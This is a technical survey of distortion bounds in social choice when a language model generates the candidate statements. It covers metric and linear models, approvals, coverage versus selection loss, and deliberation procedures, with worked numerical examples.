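# Distortion when candidate AI outputs are generated rather than fixed in advance

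## Distortion, voting and text that a model writes

Distortion measures how much welfare a group can lose when it makes a collective choice without knowing how strongly its members want each option. The idea comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences into one decision, and most of its theorems concern elections in which voters cast ballots on a fixed list of candidates. Since about 2022, researchers have also had large language models write the options. For example, a model reads what a group of people think about abortion policy and drafts a statement that they might all sign. When a company trains a chatbot on the conflicting judgements of thousands of people, the chatbot's answers are also a kind of collective choice. In both cases the options are all the texts that the model could write, and it is not obvious which of the older guarantees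 still apply.

### Utilities, rankings and approvals

The theory assumes that each person has a utility for each alternative, a number for how good that alternative would be for them. An alternative is anything the group could choose: a candidate, a law, a paragraph of text. An alternative's utilitarian welfare is the sum of everyone's utilities for it. If these utilities were known, the group could simply choose the alternative with the highest welfare. But people find such numbers hard to produce, and Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) note in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* that people may not even know their own utilities.

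Ballots therefore collect less information. A ranking records the order of the alternatives from best to worst, but not how far apart they are. An approval ballot records a yes or no for each alternative, which gives some information about how much a voter values it. But a person who barely accepts an option and a person who loves it both vote yes, and two people may have different thresholds for approval.

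Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 to measure how much welfare can be lost when a voting rule uses only people's rankings and not their utilities. The survey by Anshelevich and colleagues gives a minimal example, shown here with 100 people and two alternatives, a and b. Fifty people rank a first and fifty rank b first. Both of the following utility profiles fit those rankings, if a tiny difference in utility breaks the ties at 0.5.

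| | The 50 who rank a first | The 50 who rank b first | Welfare of a | Welfare of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile 1 | a: 0.5, b: 0.5 | a: 0, b: 1 | 25 | 75 |
| Profile 2 | a: 1, b: 0 | a: 0.5, b: 0.5 | 75 | 25 |

A voting rule receives the same ballots in both profiles. If it elects a when profile 1 is the true one, or b when profile 2 is, the group gets a third of the welfare it could have had. Tossing a coin gives an expected welfare of 50 in either profile and lowers the worst ratio from 3 to 1.5. This is the basic reason randomised rules do well in this literature. Approvals would settle this particular case. If everyone approves whatever they value at 0.4 or more, b gets 100 approvals in profile 1 and a gets only 50.

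The distortion of a rule *f* is this ratio at its worst, over every set of voters and every utility profile:

$$\mathrm{distortion}(f)=\sup\ \frac{\max_{j}\mathrm{SW}(j)}{\mathrm{SW}(f(\text{rankings}))}$$

where SW(j) is the welfare of alternative j and the rankings are the ones that the utilities produce. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always finds the best alternative.

Utilities must be restricted in some way, or the worst-case distortion is infinite. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, give a simple example in which everyone but one person prefers the same candidate, and that person's utility for the rival has no upper limit. The rankings can't rule out that the rival was far better overall. The usual remedy is to scale each person's utilities so that they sum to one. Metric distortion instead replaces utilities with costs.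 People and alternatives are points in a space, and a person's cost for an alternative is the distance to it. The distances obey the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct path). Distortion is then the total cost of the selected alternative divided by the lowest total cost of any alternative. This geometry excludes many of the profiles that cause high distortion, so the bounds are much smaller.

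Distortion can be high on average as well as in the worst case. In *Beyond the worst case*, Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023) drew everybody's values independently from one common distribution and found, to their surprise, that every voting rule still had high average distortion. But when the values were only 0 or 1, asking each person a single question about an actual value was enough to make average distortion nearly optimal. Amanatidis and colleagues had already added such "cardinal queries" to the worst-case setting in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019). A little numerical information seems to reduce distortion considerably, and a language model that predicts people's utilities can easily supply it, provided the predictions are accurate.

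### The compromise that is not on the ballot

All of this assumes that the list of alternatives is given. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) question that assumption in *Generative Social Choice*, using the 2016 Brexit referendum as an example. They describe it as a choice between the status quo and a clean break with the European Union. A compromise might have had much wider support, but it was not on the ballot.

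The classical ratio does not measure this kind of loss, because it compares the winner only with the best alternative on the ballot. Suppose that in profile 1 all 100 people would value a compromise c at 0.9 (setting aside the rule that utilities sum to one), so that its welfare is 90. If a referendum between a and b elects b, the ratio is 75 to 75, or 1, which is a perfect score. Against c, the ratio is 90 to 75, or 1.2.

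Once a model can write c, it helps to distinguish the *universe* from the *pool*. The universe is the set of all texts that the group could choose; it may be infinite, and nobody lists it. The pool is the finite set of texts that somebody generated and considered. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the space of a model's possible responses as "generated and effectively unbounded", and human feedback covers only a sparse part of it.

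### Two kinds of query and a two-part method

To find c, someone has to think of it and guess that people would like it before they have read it. An ordinary ballot requires neither step. Fish and colleagues use a language model for both. Participants describe their views in their own words, and the procedure that assembles the result has no direct access to the universe or anyone's utilities, so it relies on queries.

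A *discriminative query* asks how much a particular person would like a given text. The answer may be a utility, an approval or a preference between two texts. The person could answer directly, but no one will read thousands of drafts, so in practice a model predicts the answer from what the person wrote earlier.

A *generative query* requests a new text. In Fish and colleagues' version, the query specifies a group of people and a number r, and the ideal answer is the text in the universe that maximizes the r-th highest utility in the group. Suppose the group has three members and the universe has two texts. The members value text X at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and text Y at 0.6 each. With r = 3, the query maximizes the utility of the least happy member and returns Y. With r = 2, it maximizes the utility of the second happiest and returns X. So a large r produces a text that most of the group finds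 acceptable but may not love, and a small r produces one that a narrow faction loves. A much weaker kind of generative query is a random draw from a text generator, with no claim that the result is best for anybody.

In practice, such a query is a prompt. The follow-up work, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), prompts the model with descriptions of the people in the group and a request for a "short, strong opinion that reflects a single, clear stance", in a personal tone and without a list of viewpoints. The instruction doesn't mention r or utility. Whether the resulting text comes close to the maximum in the definition is an empirical question.

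Fish and colleagues address this gap in two steps. They first treat the model as an oracle that answers every query perfectly and look for an algorithm with a provable guarantee. They then implement the queries with a real model and measure how good the answers are. They argue that this makes the theory future-proof, because the proof still holds as models improve. That is fair, but a guarantee for perfect answers does not automatically give a nearly as good guarantee for answers that are right 95% of the time. That requires a separate proof of how errors affect the result.

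A discriminative query is also easier to test than a generative one. Researchers can show the person the text and compare their rating with the prediction. A generative query is supposed to return the best text in the universe of possible texts, but nobody knows what that text is, so they can't compare the output with it. Fish and colleagues report that their implementation consistently produces statements with high agreement. This is good evidence that the statements are useful, but rather weak evidence that nothing much better exists.

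### Where the welfare goes missing

Classical distortion arises only because we don't know how strongly people prefer things. When the candidates are generated, distortion can also arise because a good text never enters the pool. In the running example, even if we knew everybody's utilities for a and b, the group would still be left at 75 if nobody wrote c. Predicting approval adds a third source of error, since the model can wrongly predict that people like a text or that they don't.

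These causes do not simply add up, because predicted utilities remove the classical one. If a model correctly predicts every person's utility for every text in the pool, the procedure can sum the utilities and choose the text with the highest total, which eliminates the problem that Procaccia and Rosenschein described. Prediction error takes its place. Suppose profile 1 is true and the model mistakes which camp is lukewarm. It then predicts profile 2, the procedure elects a, and the group loses the same factor of 3 as before. This loss is harder to bound. Truthful rankings confine the true utilities to a known region, which makes a bound provable. A model's errors have no such limits until someone measures the errors or assumes limits, and the model may even get the order of two texts wrong.

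If the model predicts utilities, the procedure gets estimates of how strong people's preferences are, though these contain prediction errors. If the model predicts only approvals or pairwise preferences, the procedure still lacks that information and is subject to prediction errors as well.

### One statement, a slate or a policy

Researchers have studied three sorts of output, and it is easy to carry a result from one to another where it does not hold.

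The simplest case is a single statement for the whole group. The best-known system for this is the Habermas Machine of Tessler and colleagues (2024), a fine-tuned language model that drafts candidate statements and aggregates participants' rankings of them with a voting rule. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses scenarios from the Habermas Machine dataset but judges a statement by how well it fits the least satisfied participant. Low utilitarian distortion, which concerns total welfare, would not guarantee a good result on that measure.

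A *slate* is a set of statements that together represent a population. Fish and colleagues distilled the opinions of 100 US residents on abortion policy into a slate of five statements, without trying to get everyone to support one text.

For a chatbot, the output is a *response policy*, a rule that assigns to each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Developers often shape it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model that scores responses, then train the chatbot to favour responses with high scores. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define the distortion of such a training method as the best average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces. The permitted policies are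 limited because training normally keeps the new policy close to the original model. Halpern and colleagues explain that, as with the two profiles above, two populations can produce exactly the same win rates between two responses even though a different response has the higher welfare in each population.

For slates, neither a welfare ratio nor a proportionality guarantee implies the other. A welfare ratio is based on the sum of everyone's gains. Suppose 60 of 100 people hold one view and 40 another, and each person gains 1 from every statement on a five-statement slate that matches their view. Five statements for the majority give a total of 300, while three for the majority and two for the minority give 260, so the slate with the highest welfare leaves 40 people with nothing. A proportionality guarantee forbids that. The one that Fish and colleagues use, balanced justified representation,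 protects any group that is large enough to deserve a statement and agrees on one. But suppose a group needs 20 people to deserve a statement, and no statement has the approval of more than 19. Then the guarantee protects nobody, so even a slate that nobody approves of satisfies it, although another slate might please almost everyone. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) evaluates voting rules on welfare and fairness as two criteria.

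A non-exhaustive search of preprints found no theorem that bounds distortion directly for text written by a language model. The nearest result is by Gölz and colleagues, who are motivated by language models but assume a finite, given set of alternatives. Ge and colleagues want bounds that remain meaningful when there are too many possible responses to list, but they also take a set of candidates as given. Fujii, Oh and Sakaue (2026), in *Stay or Switch?*, and Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, let alternatives arrive one at a time and compare the winner only with the best that has arrived, not with others that someone might have written. The oldest related work is probably *Of the People* (2017), in which Cheng and colleagues draw the candidates at random from the voters instead of fixing a ballot; the winner competes only with the other candidate drawn.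 Fish and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers every statement in the universe, written or unwritten, but it concerns proportionality rather than distortion, and the proof needs perfect answers to both kinds of query.

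## How distortion bounds behave when the number of alternatives has no limit

The classical bounds apply to any finite list of alternatives, including a pool of texts that a model has already written. They limit the loss relative to the best text in that pool. How they change with m, the number of alternatives, matters because a model can easily write another thousand drafts. Some bounds grow so quickly with m that they soon become too loose to be useful, while others don't depend on m but need stronger assumptions about people's preferences.

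### When each person's utilities sum to one

Suppose n people each rank m alternatives, and each person's utilities sum to one. Plurality, the simplest rule, elects the alternative with the most first places. At least n/m people rank the winner first, and each of them values it at 1/m or more, since a favourite is worth at least as much as the average alternative. The winner's welfare is therefore at least n/m², while no alternative can have welfare above n, so the distortion is at most m².

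No deterministic rule does much better, as an example with m − 1 equal camps of people shows. Each camp ranks a different alternative first, and everybody ranks a compromise c second. If the rule elects c, everybody may value their favourite at 1 and c at 0, which makes the distortion infinite. If the rule elects one camp's favourite, that camp may value all m alternatives equally, at 1/m each, while everyone else values their own favourite and c at 0.5 each. The ratio is then m(m − 2)/2 + 1, which also grows like m².

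A lottery can lower the distortion to the order of √m, and *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* gives the first rule to do so. Half the time, the rule picks an alternative uniformly at random. Otherwise it draws a committee of about √m alternatives from a *stable lottery* and picks one member at random. A stable lottery is a distribution over committees such that, for any alternative, on average at most n/√m people prefer it to every member of the committee. So most people like some committee member at least as much as the best alternative, and each member has a 1/√m chance of winning. The uniform draw compensates for the remaining people because it guarantees an expected welfare of n/m. Adding the two parts gives a distortion of at most about 2√m.

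| Utilities sum to one | m = 5 | m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, upper bound m² | 25 | 100,000,000 |
| Any deterministic rule, lower bound from the example with c | 8.5 | about 50,000,000 |
| Stable-lottery rule, upper bound 2√m | about 4.5 | 200 |

With five alternatives, these guarantees are weak but still meaningful. With 10,000, the deterministic ones are worthless, and even the lottery may lose 99.5% of the achievable welfare. Large losses can actually occur with lotteries. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 texts are each the favourite of 1% of the people. Any lottery gives at least one of these texts a chance of 1% or less. If that text's supporters value it at 1 and everyone else values all 10,000 texts equally, the lottery's expected welfare is about a fiftieth of that text's welfare.

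The assumption that utilities sum to one also stops making sense as the list grows. Suppose somebody values a text at 0.3 and a model writes nine paraphrases that the person likes just as much. Each of the ten texts can then be worth at most 0.1, although nothing about the person has changed. Ge and colleagues similarly point out that adding an exact duplicate to the list changes which utilities are possible for the original alternatives. Over an infinite universe, a person could value at most ten texts at 0.1 or more and at most a hundred at 0.01 or more. With m alternatives, a person's favourite is guaranteed to be worth at least 1/m, but this guarantee shrinks to zero as m grows. It is also impossible to draw uniformly from an infinite list.

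Another convention scales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1. That still makes sense for an infinite universe, but *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* shows that the best possible distortion is again of order √m. The same holds when every utility is either 0 or 1 and people submit only rankings.

### When preferences are distances

Metric distortion has bounds that don't depend on m. For deterministic rules the best possible value is 3, with two alternatives or with 10,000.

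An example with two alternatives shows that no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 3. Alternative a is at position 0 on a line and b is at position 2. Half the people are at 1, equally far from both, and rank a first. The other half are at 2 and rank b first, so the ballots tie. If the rule elects a, people's average distance from the winner is 1.5, compared with 0.5 from b, so the ratio is 3. If it elects b, the mirror image of this arrangement gives the same ratio. A coin toss gives an expected average distance of 1, which lowers the ratio to 2.

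The triangle inequality explains why adding alternatives need not increase distortion. Suppose at least half of the n people prefer a to b, and let D be the distance between a and b. Each person who prefers a must be at least D/2 away from b, because otherwise b would be nearer. The total cost of b is therefore at least (n/2) × (D/2) = nD/4. Electing a instead of b adds at most D to the cost for each of the other people. There are at most n/2 of them, so this adds at most nD/2, which is at most twice the total cost of b. The total cost of a is therefore at most three times that of b, however many other alternatives there are.

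This guarantees a distortion of at most 3 whenever one alternative beats every other by a majority. Often none does, and finding a rule that achieves 3 in every case took several years. The Copeland rule, which elects the alternative with the most majority wins, has a distortion of 5. Munagala and Wang (2019) reached 4.236 in *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules*, and Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah reached 3 in 2020. Kizilkaya and Kempe later found a much simpler rule with the same guarantee, Plurality Veto. Each alternative starts with one point for every person who ranks it first. The people then take turns removing a point from the alternative they like least among those that still have points, and the last alternative to run out of points wins.

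However, the bound depends heavily on the voting rule. *Approval-Based Elections and Distortion of Voting Rules* (Pierczyński and Skowron, 2019) lists a metric distortion of 2m − 1 for plurality with m alternatives, which is 9 for five alternatives and 19,999 for 10,000. The bound of 3 therefore does not apply when someone generates a large pool and picks the output with the most first choices.

For randomised rules, the best possible distortion lies between 2.11264 and 2.1248. The upper bound had been about 2.753 for more than three years when Frank (2026), in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*, and Ye, working independently, lowered it to 2.5. *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (2026) reduced it further, and Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) then lowered it to 2.1248 in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*. Cai and colleagues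 credit the main ideas of their analysis to two OpenAI language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and used a computer to verify some conditions in the proof.

A weaker result in the same paper may be more useful for large pools. Its voting rule uses only how often each alternative is the favourite among any three. The rule comes from a game in which one player draws two alternatives from a lottery, the other names a challenger, and a random voter picks their favourite of the three. The first player's best lottery serves as the voting rule, and its distortion is at most 7/3. Picking the best of three texts is far easier than ranking 10,000. But 10,000 texts form about 167 billion triples, so in practice someone would have to ask voters about only a sample of them or predict most of the answers.

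### What distances require of preferences over text

Placing all people and all texts in one space restricts how much people's opinions can differ. Suppose Ann is at distance 1 from two statements about abortion, A and B, and Ben is at distance 1 from A. The path from Ben to A to Ann to B has length 3, so Ben's distance from B can't exceed 3. But suppose B is A with one more sentence, a religious argument that Ann barely notices and Ben finds intolerable. Representing Ben's opinion of B may take a distance of 10, and no arrangement of points allows that while keeping the other three distances. If Ann has no objection to either text, so that both are at distance 0 from her, the two texts must be at the same point and everyone else must be indifferent between them.

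Cai and colleagues defend the framework by pointing out that the rule has no access to the distances, so its guarantee has to hold for every set of distances that fits the ballots. This is an advantage, since nobody needs to find the right space. But the guarantee still assumes that such a space exists. Rankings can't provide evidence against that assumption, because any set of rankings fits a metric in which all distances between people and texts lie between 1 and 2. To test the assumption on real texts, you would have to ask people how strong their preferences are.

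A bound on costs can also allow a large loss of welfare. Suppose 100 people score texts from 0 to 1, and a person's cost is 1 minus their score. If the best text has a total cost of 30, its welfare is 70. A rule with distortion 3 may elect a text with a cost of 90 and a welfare of 10, a seventh of the best. If the best text has a total cost of 40, the bound allows a cost of up to 120, which rules out no text because the maximum possible cost is 100.

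### When texts are vectors

Ge and colleagues keep utilities and get rid of m in another way. They represent each text as a vector of d features, as language models do with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that captures a text's meaning. Each person also has a vector of how much they care about each feature. The numbers in each vector are non-negative and sum to one, and a person's utility for a text is the inner product of the two vectors. For example, someone who weights three features at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 values a text with features 0.5, 0.5 and 0 at 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.4. A paraphrase with the same vector is also worth 0.4, and adding it doesn't lower the original's utility.

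One deterministic rule has a distortion of order d³, where d is the number of features. For each feature, it finds the text that scores highest on that feature, which leaves at most d finalists, and then holds a plurality vote among them. Each of the n voters gives some feature a weight of at least 1/d. The finalist for that feature also scores at least 1/d on it, so every voter values their favourite finalist at 1/d² or more. The winner gets at least n/d votes, so its welfare is at least n/d³, while the maximum welfare is n. No deterministic rule can do better than order d².

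The stable-lottery idea also works here. If the rule can use the texts' vectors, the distortion is of order √d, which is the best possible. If it receives only rankings, a version with larger committees still achieves order d. It is an open question whether any deterministic rule without access to the vectors has a bound in terms of d.

These bounds hold for a pool of any size, but d may itself be large. For an embedding with 1,000 dimensions, d³ is a billion, so the deterministic guarantee is as uninformative as m² was. The lottery's bound of 2√d is about 63, which is better than nothing, and unlike 2√m it doesn't grow with the number of drafts.

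The proofs also assume that every person's vector is a weighted average of the vectors of the texts in the pool. Ge and colleagues describe this as a candidate set rich enough to express the voters' preferences. The condition is mild for a large and varied pool, but a pool of 10,000 model-written versions of the same cautious paragraph would violate it. The bound is the same for any number of texts, provided they are varied enough.

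Linear utilities also imply that a text halfway between two others can't have higher welfare than the better of them. If a text's vector is the midpoint between those of a and b, everyone's utility for it is the average of their utilities for a and b, so its welfare is the average of the two welfares. The Brexit compromise in the earlier example had a welfare of 90, against 75 and 25 for the two sides. In the linear model, such a text would need features that no blend of the two sides has. Compromises may sometimes have such features, but a model that rules out any gain from averaging two positions seems an odd fit for common-ground statements.

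Ge and colleagues also ran their rules on two real datasets. The first has five statements from the abortion survey in *Generative Social Choice*, which they embedded with a language model and then reduced to fewer dimensions. The second was MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, from which they sampled 100 voters and 25 films at a time. For each set of ballots, they calculated the worst distortion that any linear utilities consistent with the ballots could produce. They also developed a method that finds the winner, or the lottery, with the lowest worst-case distortion for those ballots. It beat the standard rules, apparently by more as d increased. To their surprise, worst-case distortion fell as d rose, although the theoretical lower bounds rise with d.

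This is encouraging evidence that real ballots produce less distortion than the worst case. It is much weaker evidence about large pools, since even 25 alternatives is a small number, and some of the data had only five. The calculation also assumes linear utilities, so it can't show whether people's utilities for the statements are actually linear.

### What a few questions about utilities buy

So far the rules have received only rankings. If they also receive answers to a few questions about actual values, distortion bounds are possible even when utilities don't sum to one.

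Suppose each person also reports how much they value their favourite, and let T be the sum of these values. No alternative can have welfare above T. Grouping the values by favourite gives m totals that sum to T, so the largest is at least T/m. Electing the alternative with the largest total therefore gives a distortion of at most m, so asking each person this one question reduces the bound from m² to m.

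Amanatidis and colleagues go much further in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*. Since a person's values only fall as you move down their ranking, a binary search can quickly find the last text they value at least, say, half as much as their favourite. For 10,000 texts this takes about 14 questions. The rule then treats every text down to that point as worth the value it found there. With order log m questions per person, where m is the number of texts, a deterministic rule gets distortion of order √m, which matches the best lottery that uses rankings alone. Repeating the search for smaller and smaller fractions approximates the person's whole utility function and makes the distortion constant. This takes order log² m questions, and log² m is about 180 for 10,000 texts. With only five texts, the search saves little or nothing over asking for all five values.

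| Questions about values, per person | Distortion of a deterministic rule |
|---|---|
| None, but utilities sum to one | order m² |
| 1 | order m |
| Order log m | order √m |
| Order log² m | constant |

With any fixed number of these questions, distortion still grows with m, though the proven lower bound grows very slowly. Anshelevich and colleagues report a conjecture that a constant number of questions should be enough for √m distortion, and order log m questions for constant distortion. If each answer is within a constant factor of the true value, only the constants in the bounds get worse. No person will answer 180 numerical questions about drafts, so a model might have to supply the answers, and this tolerance for error would then matter. The method also needs each person's full ranking of the pool, which for 10,000 texts is a much larger demand than the questions.

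### What approvals buy

An approval ballot is easier to fill in. How much it helps depends on where people draw the line.

Approval thresholds can be drawn at random. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person gets their own threshold, drawn uniformly from that range, and approves every text they value at least that much. Someone who values a text at 0.7 then approves it with probability 0.7, so a text's expected number of approvals equals its welfare. With enough people, the text with the most approvals is close to the best. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* credits Bhaskar and colleagues (2018) with a rule of this kind, whose distortion approaches 1 as the number of people grows. But if each person's utilities must sum to one over 10,000 texts, the average text gets only one approval from 10,000 people, and random variation outweighs the differences in welfare between texts.

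Fixed thresholds are less helpful. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026), which studies elections of fixed-size committees, shows that distortion still grows with m if the lowest threshold stays above 1/m. This can happen even with one winner. Suppose the threshold is 0.1, and every voter values the same one of 10,000 texts at almost 0.1 and each of the others at about 0.00009. Nobody approves any text, so the rule cannot identify the best one, and even a random pick has an expected value about 1,000 times lower.

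In the metric model, approving a text means that it lies within some radius of you. Pierczyński and Skowron calculate what happens when everyone has the same radius and the text with the most approvals wins. The answer depends on p, the share of people who approve the best text:

$$\text{distortion}\le\begin{cases}(1-p)/p & 0<p\le 1/4\\ 3 & 1/4\le p\le 1/2\\ (2-p)/(1-p) & 1/2\le p<1\end{cases}$$

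If between a quarter and a half of the people approve the best text, the distortion is at most 3 for a pool of any size. The bound rises to 9 if only 10% approve it and to 11 if 90% do. When everybody approves everything, there is no bound. This is a problem for common-ground statements, because if you ask people whether they could live with a text, nearly everyone may say yes to the best one, and the approval count is then a poor guide to total cost. Pierczyński and Skowron show that some common radius always keeps the distortion to 11/3 or less, but the rankings alone are not enough to find it.

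Telling people to approve their top ten texts doesn't work either. Everyone might love one text and have little use for the other nine, yet all ten would tie. *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls* (Frank and Peters, 2026) fixes this with a preliminary poll of first choices. Each person then goes down their ranking and approves texts until the approved set includes the favourites of at least 38.2% of the people. The distortion is at most 4.236 for any m, and small errors in the poll raise it only slightly. Each person makes a number of comparisons proportional to m, which is fewer than a full ranking takes but still far too many for a pool of 10,000.

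A rule that combines approvals with full rankings and the distances between alternatives can achieve distortion below 3, but *Improved Metric Distortion via Threshold Approvals* (2023) proves that no deterministic rule can get below 2 with this information. These distances are hard to determine for candidates in an election. An embedding would supply them immediately for texts, but the guarantee would apply only if they fitted the same metric as people's costs.

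## The loss from good texts that are never generated

The bounds so far compare the winner only with the best text in the pool. To count texts that nobody wrote, we can split the total loss into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{best in universe}}{\text{selected}}=\underbrace{\frac{\text{best in universe}}{\text{best in pool}}}_{\text{coverage loss}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\text{best in pool}}{\text{selected}}}_{\text{selection loss}}$$

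Each term is the welfare of a text. In the Brexit example, the coverage loss is 90/75 = 1.2, because nobody wrote the compromise c. If the vote elects a instead of b, the selection loss is 75/25 = 3 and the total loss is 3.6. A better voting rule could reduce the selection loss to 1, but only a better pool of texts can reduce the coverage loss.

### Adding coverage loss to a distortion bound

With costs, the ratios are inverted, so the cost of the best text is in the denominator. *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah, 2020) introduced a voting rule with metric distortion 3 on any pool. If such a rule selects from a pool whose best text costs at most ρ times as much as the best text in the universe, the selected text costs at most 3ρ times as much as the best text in the universe. This bound comes from multiplying the two factors and is not a published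 theorem.

For Plurality Veto, the rule in which people take turns removing points, a similar derivation gives a better bound. Let o be the best text in the universe, and assume that it fits the same metric as everything else. When person i removes a point from text x, the eventual winner w still has points and i likes x least, so i is at least as close to w as to x. The point came from some person j, whose favourite in the pool is x. Going from i to x by way of o and j can't be shorter than going directly, so

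$$d(i,w)\le d(i,x)\le d(i,o)+d(o,j)+d(j,x)$$

Over the whole procedure, each person appears once as i and once as j. Adding up all the removals gives

$$\text{cost}(w)\le 2\,\text{cost}(o)+F$$

where F is the sum of everyone's distance from their own favourite in the pool. F is at most the cost of the best text in the pool, so the winner costs at most 2 + ρ times as much as o. For ρ = 2 this is 4 instead of 6, and for ρ = 5 it is 7 instead of 15.

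By the bound with F, a pool can be good even if no text in it is good for everybody. If each person can find a text in it that they agree with completely, F is zero and the winner's cost is at most twice that of the best text in the universe.

The m² and √m bounds for utilities do not combine with coverage loss in this way, because they assume that each person's utilities sum to one over the pool. If each person's utilities sum to one over the universe instead, one person's utilities for the pool might add up to 0.9 and another's to 0.001. A vote that counts both people equally can then elect a text that hardly benefits anyone.

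### What more drafts can reach

The simplest way to enlarge a pool is to run the same prompt again. Suppose we could rank everything a model might write by welfare, and call the best fraction e of its output the top. If we draw m texts independently, the probability that none of them is in the top is (1 − e)^m.

The Habermas Machine draws 16 statements in each run, according to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen draws include a text from the top 1% only about 15% of the time. The system does four runs, for a total of 64 draws, which include such a text about 47% of the time.

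| Top share e | Chance with 16 draws | Chance with 64 draws | Draws needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 15% | 47% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 2,995 |

These numbers don't depend on the size of the universe, but they are relative to what this model writes with this prompt. If nearly all of its drafts are the same cautious paragraph in different words, the top 1% may be hardly better than the average draft. If the model writes something like c once in a million drafts, a 95% chance of getting it takes about three million draws, and if it never writes anything like c, no number of draws will help. Knowing that a draft is in the top 1% also puts no limit on ρ, because a percentile doesn't measure how much better the best unwritten text is.

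Chooi and colleagues define their guarantees for common-ground statements relative to the generator's distribution, and they warn that people must find this distribution broadly acceptable.

### Drawing the alternatives from the voters

Texts can also come from the participants themselves. *Of the People* studies the simplest case, in which two randomly chosen voters stand as candidates and the majority decides. If voters are points on a line, the expected distortion is at most 4 − 2√2 (about 1.17), compared with 3 for the worst fixed pair of candidates.

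In the worst case for this rule, just under 50% of the voters are at −1, 29% are just to the right of 0, and 21% are at 1. The majority makes a mistake only when a candidate from −1 meets one from 1, which happens about 21% of the time. The voters near 0 are slightly closer to 1, so the candidate from 1 wins, with an average distance of 1.29 from the voters compared with 0.71 for the loser. In the worst fixed pair, only the candidate was at 1. Here, having fewer voters at 1 makes electing a candidate from there worse, but also makes such a candidate less likely to stand.

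In general metric spaces, the worst-case expected distortion is between 1.5 and 2 − 1/652 when the candidates come from the same distribution as the voters. When they come from a different distribution, it is exactly 2, even on a line. For example, suppose just under half of the voters are at −1, the rest are just to the right of 0, and each of the two candidates is equally likely to be at −1 or 1. Half the time the candidates are at different points, and the distortion is then 3. A language model's drafts are more like candidates from a different distribution, unless they happen to match the range of views among the participants. Researchers can try to improve the match by prompting the model to write as randomly chosen members of the population.

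The 1.17 covers only selection loss, because it compares the winner with the other candidate drawn. In the example with three groups, both candidates come from 1 about 4% of the time. This counts as a perfect result, even though the average distance is 1.83 times what it would be at the best location. Including these cases raises the expected loss from 1.17 to 1.21.

*On the Distortion of Voting with Multiple Representative Candidates* (Cheng, Dughmi and Kempe, 2017) extends the model to any number of candidates. Its upper bounds do include coverage loss, because they compare the winner with the best location in the whole space. With n candidates drawn from the voters, any voting rule has an expected loss of at most n + 1. Under Borda count, which gives a candidate more points the higher each voter ranks them, the expected loss stays below a fixed constant for any number of candidates and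 any metric space. The same is true of approval voting if everyone approves a fixed fraction of the candidates, such as the top third.

Under plurality voting, the loss can grow in proportion to n. Suppose 98% of voters hold slightly different versions of a moderate view and 2% are far away. If 100 people stand as candidates and only one comes from the distant group, the moderate candidates split the vote and get about 1% each, so the distant candidate wins with 2%. A pool with dozens of near-identical drafts and one outlier could have the same problem.

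Even the ideal text of one randomly chosen voter comes with a useful guarantee, provided that people can write down their ideal text. By the triangle inequality, its average distance from the voters is, in expectation, at most twice that of the best text in the universe. A single text drawn from a language model has no such guarantee, because it may be far from every voter.

But if people each write their own ideal text, they may never produce a good compromise. Suppose each of 100 people has an ideal text at distance 1 from a compromise and at distance 2 from everyone else's ideal. The total distance from all 100 people is 100 for the compromise and 198 for each ideal text. The coverage loss is therefore 1.98 even if all 100 people contribute, because nobody writes the compromise.

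### Letting people bargain over new alternatives

Before language models could write such compromises, *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to find them. Its example is a university that asks students how to improve the campus. The students suggest a new gym, library and student centre, but the best plan may be a package that none of them had in mind.

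The procedure starts with one person's ideal outcome. In each round, two randomly chosen people bargain over a replacement. If they agree on one, it becomes the current outcome for the next pair; if they don't, the current outcome stays. Fain and colleagues assume that each pair reaches the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximizes the product of the two people's gains over the current outcome. If several outcomes tie, the pair picks the one closest to the current outcome.

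For instance, suppose the current plan is gym equipment and scholarships. One person wants gym equipment and better dining, and the other wants better dining and scholarships. If each person judges a plan by the number of items on which it differs from their ideal, the two agree on a plan with all three items, which nobody had proposed. That plan differs from each person's ideal by one item, while the current plan differs by two.

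The strongest result applies to *median graphs*. In these networks, any three points have a median, the only point that lies on a shortest path between each pair. Lines, trees, grids and lists of yes-or-no decisions all have this structure. The bargaining outcome is the median of the two people's ideals and the current outcome. As the rounds continue, the expected distortion approaches a limit of at most 1.208. It falls below 1.22 within nine rounds, which involve at most 20 people, whatever the size of the population. This bound compares the outcome with the best point in the whole space, so it includes both coverage loss and selection loss.

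By contrast, a rule that can only choose some participant's ideal can't guarantee a distortion below 2 on these graphs, for the reason shown in the example with 198. One round of bargaining isn't enough either, because any rule that picks the median of three participants' ideals has a distortion of at least 1.316.

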